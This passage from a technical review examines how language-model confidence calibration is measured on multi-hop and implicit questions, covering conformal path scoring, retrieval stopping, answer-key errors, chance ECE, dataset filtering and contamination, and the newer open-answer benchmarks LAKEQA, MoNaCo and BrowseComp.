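One can also score the whole chain as a unit instead of combining its steps. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. To answer "Where did the director of *Inception* study?", a program starts at the film, follows the link to its director, Christopher Nolan, and then follows the link to where he studied, University College London.

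Their method returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs some questions with known answers. Each candidate answer gets a score $S$ for how badly it fits the question. If there are $n$ known questions and the user accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = \text{the } \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n} \text{ quantile of the scores of the right answers.}$$

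For a new question, the program returns every candidate that scores at or below the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the returned set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee requires the known questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Lin and colleagues show that an earlier method breaks this requirement by setting a threshold at every hop. If the first threshold excludes Nolan, the program can't reach University College London, however loose the second threshold is. The scores at the second hop therefore depend on the first threshold, which depends on all the known questions. Using a threshold at every hop can also exclude more right answers, because even if the right entity passed each of three thresholds 90% of the time, it might pass all three only 70% of the time, as in the first row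 of the table of dependent mistakes.

Lin and colleagues instead score complete paths and set one threshold across questions. Only the questions need to be exchangeable, so the steps within a path may depend on one another in any way. They trained a small network to score the paths, using correct paths and wrong ones that leave the correct route at some hop. Their prediction sets contained a right answer 45% more often on average than those of earlier conformal methods, and were 52% smaller.

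The guarantee covers sets of answers, while ECE measures the calibration of confidence in single answers. Like a good overall ECE, the guarantee can hide failures on one kind of question. It would also be of little use for StrategyQA, where the set {yes, no} always contains the right answer.

### Stopping before the evidence is complete

A system that retrieves evidence in rounds shows a kind of confidence whenever it stops searching. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) studied this with eleven models and 1,186 chemistry questions that need one to four hops. The first search uses the question as its query and returns ten passages. The model then either writes a query for the next missing fact or gives its final answer, with a limit of five searches.

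Astaraki and colleagues call a model overconfident if it answers when its searches have covered less than 80% of the hops and the evidence is still insufficient. A hop counts as covered if any retrieved passage mentions its key entity or relationship. They also flag the opposite fault, which is to keep searching after finding enough evidence.

With at most four hops, meeting the 80% threshold requires covering every hop, because even three out of four is only 75%. Longer chains give more chances to miss a hop. If a search found each hop 90% of the time, independently, it would cover every hop in 90% of one-hop questions but only 66% of four-hop questions. A rise in early stopping from one to four hops would therefore not prove that a model had become worse at judging when to stop.

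This overconfidence differs from what ECE measures because it involves neither a stated probability nor the correctness of the answer. A model that always stated 60% confidence after covering three of four hops, and was right 60% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but the test would still flag every answer as overconfident. A model can also stop early because it already knows the missing fact. Without any documents, the eleven models answered 37% of the questions correctly on average, so the analysis concentrated on questions that models could not answer from memory.

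Complete evidence does not ensure a right answer either. When Astaraki and colleagues gave the models all the correct paragraphs at once, with nothing irrelevant among them, average accuracy was 69%. When the models searched for themselves in rounds, it was 81%:

| Model | No documents | All correct paragraphs at once | Searching in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% |
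| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% |

GPT-4o scored 26 points higher when it searched than when it received the right paragraphs, and much of the difference comes from writing out the reasoning. It wrote about ten tokens per answer when it received the paragraphs and about 450 when it searched. When asked to reason step by step over the same paragraphs, it reached 78.1%, which accounts for 22 of the 26 points. The remaining four may come from taking the evidence one piece at a time.

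*PRISM* (2025) describes another retrieval system and reports a similar gap between having the evidence and using it. The system had found all the evidence for about 33% of the answers that did not exactly match the answer key on HotpotQA, and for 53% of those on MuSiQue. Exact matching counts some differences in wording as errors, so the true shares may be smaller. Even so, confidence that the search is complete isn't enough to justify confidence in the answer.

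### Whether partial evidence makes errors more confident

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, claims that confirming one fact out of three raises a model's rate of confident wrong answers, while complete evidence removes them. The paper plausibly proposes that a model hedges when it has no confirmed facts, but once it has one, it fills in the rest from memory and writes the result fluently. A search that finds only some of the facts needed for an implicit question could have the same effect.

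The experiment used 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, whose steps are explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question from retrieved passages, and then again with one, two or three true intermediate facts added to the prompt. Lathkar estimated confidence from how often the answer used hedging phrases and specific names.

The measured quantity is not the rate of confident wrong answers, however. It is an AUROC that shows how well confidence predicts whether a second system, which retrieves facts from a knowledge graph, would have done better on the question. A score above 0.5 means that the model sounded more confident on questions where the other system had the advantage. The results were:

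| True facts added | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The claimed effect is a rise of 0.043 with the first fact, from 0.613 to 0.656. Lathkar's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, so they do not show that the two scores differ from each other. With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.04, about as large as the rise.

The rise also depends on the conditions. With a second confidence measure that considers more features of the answer, the score for the same answers fell from 0.616 to 0.589. The score also fell when Lathkar used Llama 3.1 8B, removed the retrieved passages, or switched to four-hop questions, and it stayed almost flat on two-hop questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the first fact lowered the score on one confidence measure and raised it on the other. Lathkar interprets this pattern as a law in which the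 number of facts needed to trigger the effect depends on the chain's length and the model's strength. With so few questions and so many conditions, chance could explain much of the pattern.

A design problem also affects the result for three facts. Lathkar labelled each question once, by whether the graph system did better on it without added facts, and used those labels throughout. The scores for one, two and three facts therefore don't show whether the answers given with those facts were wrong. In MuSiQue, the answer to the last sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, so the third fact gives the answer away. A score near 0.5 is to be expected once the model can repeat that answer, because there is little reason for its confidence to follow labels based on its earlier answers.

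More directly, the paper reports that when Claude Sonnet had only the retrieved passages, it gave 33% of its wrong answers with high confidence on two-hop questions, 48% on three-hop and 30% on four-hop. Confident errors are therefore common in this setting, but it is still unclear whether a single true fact makes them more common.

The evidence that incomplete retrieved text damages answers is firmer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked four open models trivia questions twice, then gave them one retrieved sentence. Among questions that a model had got wrong both times, a sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76%, depending on the model, and a sentence without it corrected 2% to 12%. On questions that a model had answered correctly both times, sentences without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

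Tran suggests checking that evidence contains a possible answer before using it to correct a model, but warns that this is only a rule of thumb. The check works for trivia, where the answer is a name that can appear in a sentence. It has no obvious equivalent for StrategyQA. For example, the paragraphs for the question about sunlight in the Black Sea give two depths, which a system has to compare to tell that they support "no".

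## What limits a yes/no question set as a test of confidence

A calibration score depends on the test questions as well as on the model. StrategyQA has a small test set and some wrong or disputed answers. Older models tended to get its questions wrong, and most of its answers have been public for years. Each of these problems can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated or hide real miscalibration. Newer question sets avoid some of these problems, but their questions mostly state the reasoning steps, and few sets score confidence.

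### Errors in the answer key

In their sample of 100 recorded answers, Geva and colleagues disagreed with 2 and could not settle 4. Suppose a model is always right and always 100% confident. If the answer key is wrong only on the 2 disputed questions, the model's measured accuracy is 98% and its ECE is 0.02. If the key also differs from the model on the 4 unsettled questions, the ECE is 0.06. The model could then lower its ECE by stating 96% every time, even though all its answers are correct.

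These percentages are rough because the sample was small. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

Errors in the key do the most damage to confident answers. If the key is wrong on a fraction $e$ of questions, whatever the model answers, then a group of answers with true accuracy $a$ appears to have accuracy

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a + e(1-2a).$$

With a label error rate of $e = 0.04$, a group of answers that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 91.4% of the time. The drop is less than a point for a group that is right 60% of the time, and zero at 50%. A calibrated model therefore looks overconfident at high confidence, where real overconfidence also usually appears.

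Most published errors are much larger than this. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 had an ECE of 16.1 points with the plain prompt, so even a six-point correction would leave it clearly overconfident. But the same correction would matter a great deal for GPT-4's best result, an ECE of 3.5 points.

One remedy is to recheck the answer key wherever a confident model's answer differs from it. Rechecking only those questions would favor the model, because it would miss the ones where the model and the key are both wrong. A fair check would also cover a random sample of the answers that match the key.

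### How much error chance alone produces

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers StrategyQA's 490 test questions with confidence near 80%, and a researcher sorts the answers into ten groups of 49. Each group should contain about 39 right answers, but by luck one may contain 35 and another 43. The standard deviation of a group's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{49}} \approx 0.057.$$

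ECE averages the absolute size of the gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. For a roughly normal quantity, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore about $0.80 \times 0.057 \approx 0.046$, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. On most tests, its ECE would be between about 0.025 and 0.07.

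With $N$ questions, $M$ equal groups and accuracy near $p$ in each, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,M\,p(1-p)}{\pi N}}.$$

For confidence near 80%, this comes to:

| Questions | ECE by chance, 10 groups | ECE by chance, 15 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.087 |
| 229 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| 490 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| 2,290 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

Chance adds less to ECE in two cases. The first is when a model nearly always states the same confidence. With equal-width bins, nearly all its answers then fall into one bin, and on 490 questions chance alone produces an ECE of only about 0.014. The second is when the ECE is already large. If a model is overconfident by 25 points in every bin, luck might shrink some gaps to 20 points and widen others to 30, but these changes cancel in the average.

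Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the large differences in calibration error on StrategyQA, such as GPT-3's 41.8 against GPT-4's 16.1. GPT-4's errors of 3.5 and 5.9, from two ways of combining five answers, are less reliable. A perfectly calibrated model could easily produce either figure on 490 questions, though on 2,290 both would be higher than chance explains. GPT-3.5's errors of 22.0 with one answer and 23.3 with five are too close to separate, because its accuracy alone has a standard error of about two points on 490 questions and one point on 2,290.

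The study by Donaldson and colleagues used 200 questions from each dataset. The rise in GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.370 to 0.481 when they combined the scores of several stages is too large to be luck, but the difference between their two models on HotpotQA (0.138 against 0.112) could be luck. With 200 questions and about 57% of answers right, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of 0.04 around 0.5, so the planner's AUROC of 0.47 for GPT-4.1 Nano is indistinguishable from chance, and its 0.41 for GPT-3.5 is borderline.

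Researchers can deal with most of this by repeatedly resampling the questions and reporting how much the score varies. They can also report the Brier score, which doesn't have this bias because it needs no groups.

### Too few questions to check each kind separately

Small numbers become a bigger obstacle when someone wants to know whether a model is calibrated on each kind of question. Manggala and colleagues require this explicitly. A model meets their standard if

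$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = s) = p$$

for every confidence level $p$ and every group $s$ of similar questions. This is harder to meet than ordinary calibration, because overconfidence on one topic can't cancel underconfidence on another.

Manggala and colleagues formed the groups by converting each question-and-answer pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then repeatedly splitting these lists so that similar pairs stayed together. They then corrected the confidence within each group. With one of their prompts, the average within-group error for the model Mistral on MMLU exam questions was 0.53 before correction, 0.39 after an ordinary correction that ignored the groups, and 0.16 after their best method, which also uses the rest of the data when correcting small groups.

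The method would be difficult to apply to StrategyQA because the test set has only 490 questions. According to Manggala and colleagues, a set of 1,000 answers needs about 300 in each bin to guarantee, with high probability, that no bin is off by more than 10 percentage points. StrategyQA has enough test questions to fill only one such bin. Questions that depend on dates make up about a tenth of the set, or roughly 49 questions. With about five of these in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.14.

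Grouping questions by meaning may also produce the wrong groups. The question about Aristotle's laptop and the one about a president forwarding lolcats both require comparing dates, but software that compares their text might well separate them because their subjects differ. StrategyQA's decompositions would be a better basis for grouping, since they state the hidden step.

### Questions that older models got wrong

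StrategyQA's filter kept 2,835 of the 6,140 questions that workers wrote, and tended to keep those that RoBERTa models got wrong. If a newer model would get 80% of all 6,140 right and always states 80% confidence, it is calibrated on the full set. But if it shares some of RoBERTa's misleading associations, it will do better on the rejected questions than on the kept ones. If it gets 88% of the rejected questions right, it must get about 71% of the kept ones right. A researcher who tests it on StrategyQA will find it overconfident by nine percentage points, although it would be underconfident by eight on the rejected questions.

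The distortion depends on how closely the new model's errors resemble RoBERTa's. Recent models contain far more knowledge than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, and their remaining errors may have little in common with its errors. A model's stated confidence might also be lower on the harder questions, in which case the filter would not harm its calibration score.

Because Geva and colleagues released all 3,305 rejected questions, researchers can test whether the filter is the main cause of a model's overconfidence. They would give the model the kept and rejected questions with the same prompt, then compare its accuracy and average confidence on each set. Similar overconfidence on both sets would rule out the filter as the main cause, while overconfidence on the kept questions and underconfidence on the rejected ones would suggest that the filter is responsible. Researchers can also compare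 questions by the same writers, because the six people who wrote the 490 test questions also wrote 484 of the rejected ones.

The workers who flagged wrong answers never saw the rejected questions that serve as the control. The wording of some of these questions may also give away the answer. Someone would need to review a sample by hand before relying much on the comparison.

The filter may also have increased the share of questions with wrong recorded answers. When the recorded answer is wrong, a RoBERTa model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which makes the filter more likely to keep the question. Suppose each of the eight models in the filter independently gave the true answer 60% of the time. The filter would then keep 52% of correctly labeled questions and 85% of mislabeled ones. If 2% of the recorded answers were wrong before filtering, about 3.2% would be wrong afterward. Workers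 later removed 55 questions with wrong answers, so the final share could be lower.

### Leaked answers and a shrinking number of errors

A language model trained on web text since 2021 may have seen the 2,290 training questions with their answers. A high score alone doesn't show whether the model memorized them.

Memorized answers would improve both main confidence scores, ECE and AUROC, without making the model's confidence more informative on the questions it has to work out. Suppose a model states 90% on every question and gets 70% right, which gives an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.5. It then memorizes half the answers and states 100% on those. On the other half it still states 90% and gets 70% right, so it is as overconfident there as before and no better at picking out its errors. Yet its overall ECE falls to 0.10 and its AUROC rises to 0.79.

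The answers to the 490 test questions are unpublished, so a model that is much better calibrated on the public questions than on these has probably seen the public answers. Reproducing mistakes in the answer key is another sign of this. For example, a model that knows the law of England and Wales should disagree with the recorded answer that members of The Police could not perform lawful arrests. A model that matches the key on more than about 98% of questions has probably learned some of the key's mistakes.

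The 2025 reasoning models tested by Mei and colleagues were still roughly ten points or more below that ceiling. As models approach it, AUROC becomes unreliable because there are so few errors left to rank. For confidence that carries no information, the standard error of AUROC is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_R + n_W + 1}{12\,n_R\,n_W}},$$

where $n_R$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. On 490 questions, a model that is right 65% of the time makes about 172 errors, and the standard error is 0.027. At 96% it makes about 20 errors, and the standard error rises to 0.066. Useless confidence could then score anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63.

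As models improve, errors in the answer key also make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, which makes the same dataset a worse test of how well confidence ranks answers. Suppose a model is actually right on 95% of the questions and its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC should be 1. If the key is wrong on a random 4% of questions, about 42 of the 490 answers count as wrong, and about 19 of those are actually right. Because the key's errors are random, these 19 should have about the same confidence as the other right answers, so the measured AUROC falls to about 0.78. With the same key and a true accuracy of 70%, it would fall only to about 0.95. A person could check all 42 answers by hand.

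### Newer sets with open answers

Replacing yes/no questions with open ones would make lucky right answers rarer and let confidence range from 0 to 100%. Three recent sets ask for open answers, but their steps are less hidden than StrategyQA's:

| Set | Questions | What the wording leaves out | Form of the answers | Confidence scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (2021) | 2,780 | Usually the reasoning steps | Yes or no | By later researchers |
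| LAKEQA (2026) | 1,007 | Names of the documents needed | Mostly numbers and dates | No |
| MoNaCo (2025) | 1,315 | Steps, in some questions | Lists, numbers, names, some yes/no | No |
| BrowseComp (2025) | 1,266 | The identity of what the clues describe | Short facts | Yes |

In *LAKEQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models search about 40 million files from Wikipedia and US government data. A typical task needs 13 documents. In one task, the model has to find the neighborhoods bordering Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, list their elementary schools, keep those with an average class size of at most 10, and pick the one with the fewest violent incidents. The annotators built each task one step at a time, then rewrote it as a single question that did not name the documents.

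LAKEQA describes its steps as implicit, but in a different sense from StrategyQA. Its question about schools has to mention the limit on class size, because nothing else would lead a model to it. LAKEQA questions average 101 tokens, while StrategyQA's average fewer than ten words. Much of the difficulty in LAKEQA is finding where the facts are, whereas a reader of StrategyQA's Aristotle question first has to realize which facts matter.

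Scoring these answers is easier than deciding the correct answer to a StrategyQA question. In a subset of 135 tasks, 70% of the answers were numbers or dates. Exact matching and human judges scored GPT-5.2 the same on all but one task, where the model wrote "Pittsburgh, PA" instead of "Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania". At least four annotators reviewed every task. The paper measures accuracy, cost, running time and the choice of documents, but not confidence.

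The records show where each attempt failed. GPT-5.2 got 24 of the 135 tasks right. In 31 others, its searches found none of the required datasets, and in 56 they found at least one but the model opened none. It should have had low confidence when it had opened none of the files it needed, and asking for a percentage with each answer would have shown whether it did.

In *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) aimed for questions that people might really ask. Workers wrote them from the point of view of imagined people, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Some questions have explicit steps. One asks whether Europe's left-wing parties are likelier than its right-wing ones to have women as leaders. Answering it takes 719 Wikipedia pages, but the comparison is stated in the question. Another asks which traditional Bulgarian dishes would suit someone allergic to eggs and dairy.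 This one is implicit because the reader has to think of looking up ingredients. MoNaCo includes decompositions, so a researcher could use StrategyQA's rule of thumb to pick out its implicit questions.

Many answers are lists, which MoNaCo scores by precision (the share of the model's items that are right), recall (the share of the right items that it found) and F1, which combines them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged an F1 of 61.2% and gave a perfect answer to 38.7% of the questions. MoNaCo's results do not include confidence, and a single percentage for a list could mean either the chance that the whole list is right or the share of its items that are. Asking for confidence in each item would miss omissions. When GPT-4o answered 18 intermediate questions with more than 500 right answers each, its precision was 81% and its recall 2.5%. If it had stated 81% confidence in every item,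 it would have been calibrated despite leaving out nearly all the right answers.

MoNaCo could be more useful for testing confidence in single steps. It includes about 90,000 intermediate questions with answers, and about 40,000 of these are yes/no questions.

The answer key will also go out of date. Wolfson and colleagues expect 16.1% of the answers to change every year and another 34.1% every few years. If all the yearly answers had changed, a model that gave the current answer to every question with full confidence would have an ECE of about 0.16 against last year's key. They recorded the date of each answer and labeled how soon it was likely to change, so a tester can drop the questions whose answers are likely to have changed or ask for the answer as of the recorded date.

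### What BrowseComp's confidence scores show

BrowseComp is the only one of these three sets whose standard prompt requires a confidence percentage along with the answer. Its questions are hard to research but have short answers that are easy to check. For example, a question might list five characteristics, and the model has to find the person who matches them. Because the wording supplies the clues, such a question is mostly explicit by the rule of thumb.

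Live web searches change from day to day, which makes results hard to compare. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore fixed a collection of 100,195 documents and kept the 830 questions whose answers people could verify from it. They tested the same models with BM25 and with a newer search model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings instead of words:

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Calibration error, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Calibration error, Qwen3 |
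|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 29.3% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 12.6% | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 13.5% | 70.1% | 9.1% |

With BM25, the first four models were about equally accurate, but their calibration errors ranged from 22% to 69%. If the measure is ECE and the models were overconfident throughout, GPT-4.1 stated about 84% confidence on average and Claude Opus 4 about 38%. A yes/no test could not separate them this widely, because a model that is guessing gets half the questions right and its confidence should not fall below 50%, so its overconfidence can't exceed 50 points.

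Better search lowered the calibration error of five of these models, mainly by raising their accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 21 points, while its average confidence rose by about 7 on the same assumptions. For o3, confidence rose more than accuracy. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, had earlier found that DeepSeek R1's calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it, and reported the same trend in BrowseComp. Giving a model search for the first time may raise its confidence whether or not it finds the answer, while replacing poor search with good search makes it more likely to find the answer.

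BrowseComp-Plus does not report AUROC, so its results don't show how well confidence ranked the answers.

These sets also have problems of selection and sample size. To collect evidence for BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question with its answer and asked for supporting web pages. They dropped 124 of the 1,266 questions because o3 returned a badly formatted reply or declined out of low confidence. The remaining questions may therefore suit o3 better than the full set would, making its measured calibration error too low.

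Running these tests is expensive, so some researchers use fewer questions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version of BrowseComp, computes calibration error on 300 questions for models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes a smaller BrowseComp with 60 questions for development and 60 for validation. With ten equal groups and confidence near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.07 on 300 questions and about 0.16 on 60.

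Open answers also need a judge, usually another language model, whose mistakes affect calibration just as errors in an answer key do. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while the official protocol described in *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) still includes calibration error but uses Qwen3-32B. Small differences between the two papers' scores may therefore come from the judges.

### When several answers are right

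Answer agreement can be too high on yes/no questions because mistakes coincide. Open questions with several right answers can cause the opposite problem, since a model that knows more than one of them may alternate between them, which makes agreement too low.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model for an over-the-counter headache drug. In 20 samples, the model answers acetaminophen 6 times, ibuprofen 12 times and incorrectly twice. It is right 90% of the time, but its confidence in acetaminophen, measured by agreement between samples, is only 30%.

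To measure the effect, they built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions follow templates, such as asking for one person who won a given award between two years. Widening the range of years adds right answers while leaving the rest of the question alone. None of this requires a hidden step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

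| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Answer agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 |

Agreement was on average about three points higher than accuracy on questions with one right answer, but 26 points lower on questions with six. Stated confidence hardly changed and was far too high throughout. Agreement fell more for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (15 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter version (6 points), probably because the larger model knew more of the right answers. When Wang, Ni and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of agreement was 75.3, compared with 80.2 on questions with a single answer.

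To address this, they add up the probabilities that the model assigned to its sampled answers, so that ibuprofen and acetaminophen both count toward its measured confidence. This raised AUROC on the mixed set slightly, to 76.7. They call the result better calibration, although AUROC measures only ranking. The method would fail on StrategyQA because "yes" and "no" can't both be right, and their probabilities add up to about 1 on every question, however unsure the model is.

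Rewriting implicit yes/no questions as open questions could solve one problem but create another. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has one right answer, but "What could Aristotle have written with?" has several, and a model that can produce all of them might appear less certain than one that can produce only "reed pen". "How many years after Aristotle's death did the first laptop appear?" has a single numerical answer, but it states the comparison of dates that the original question left implicit.
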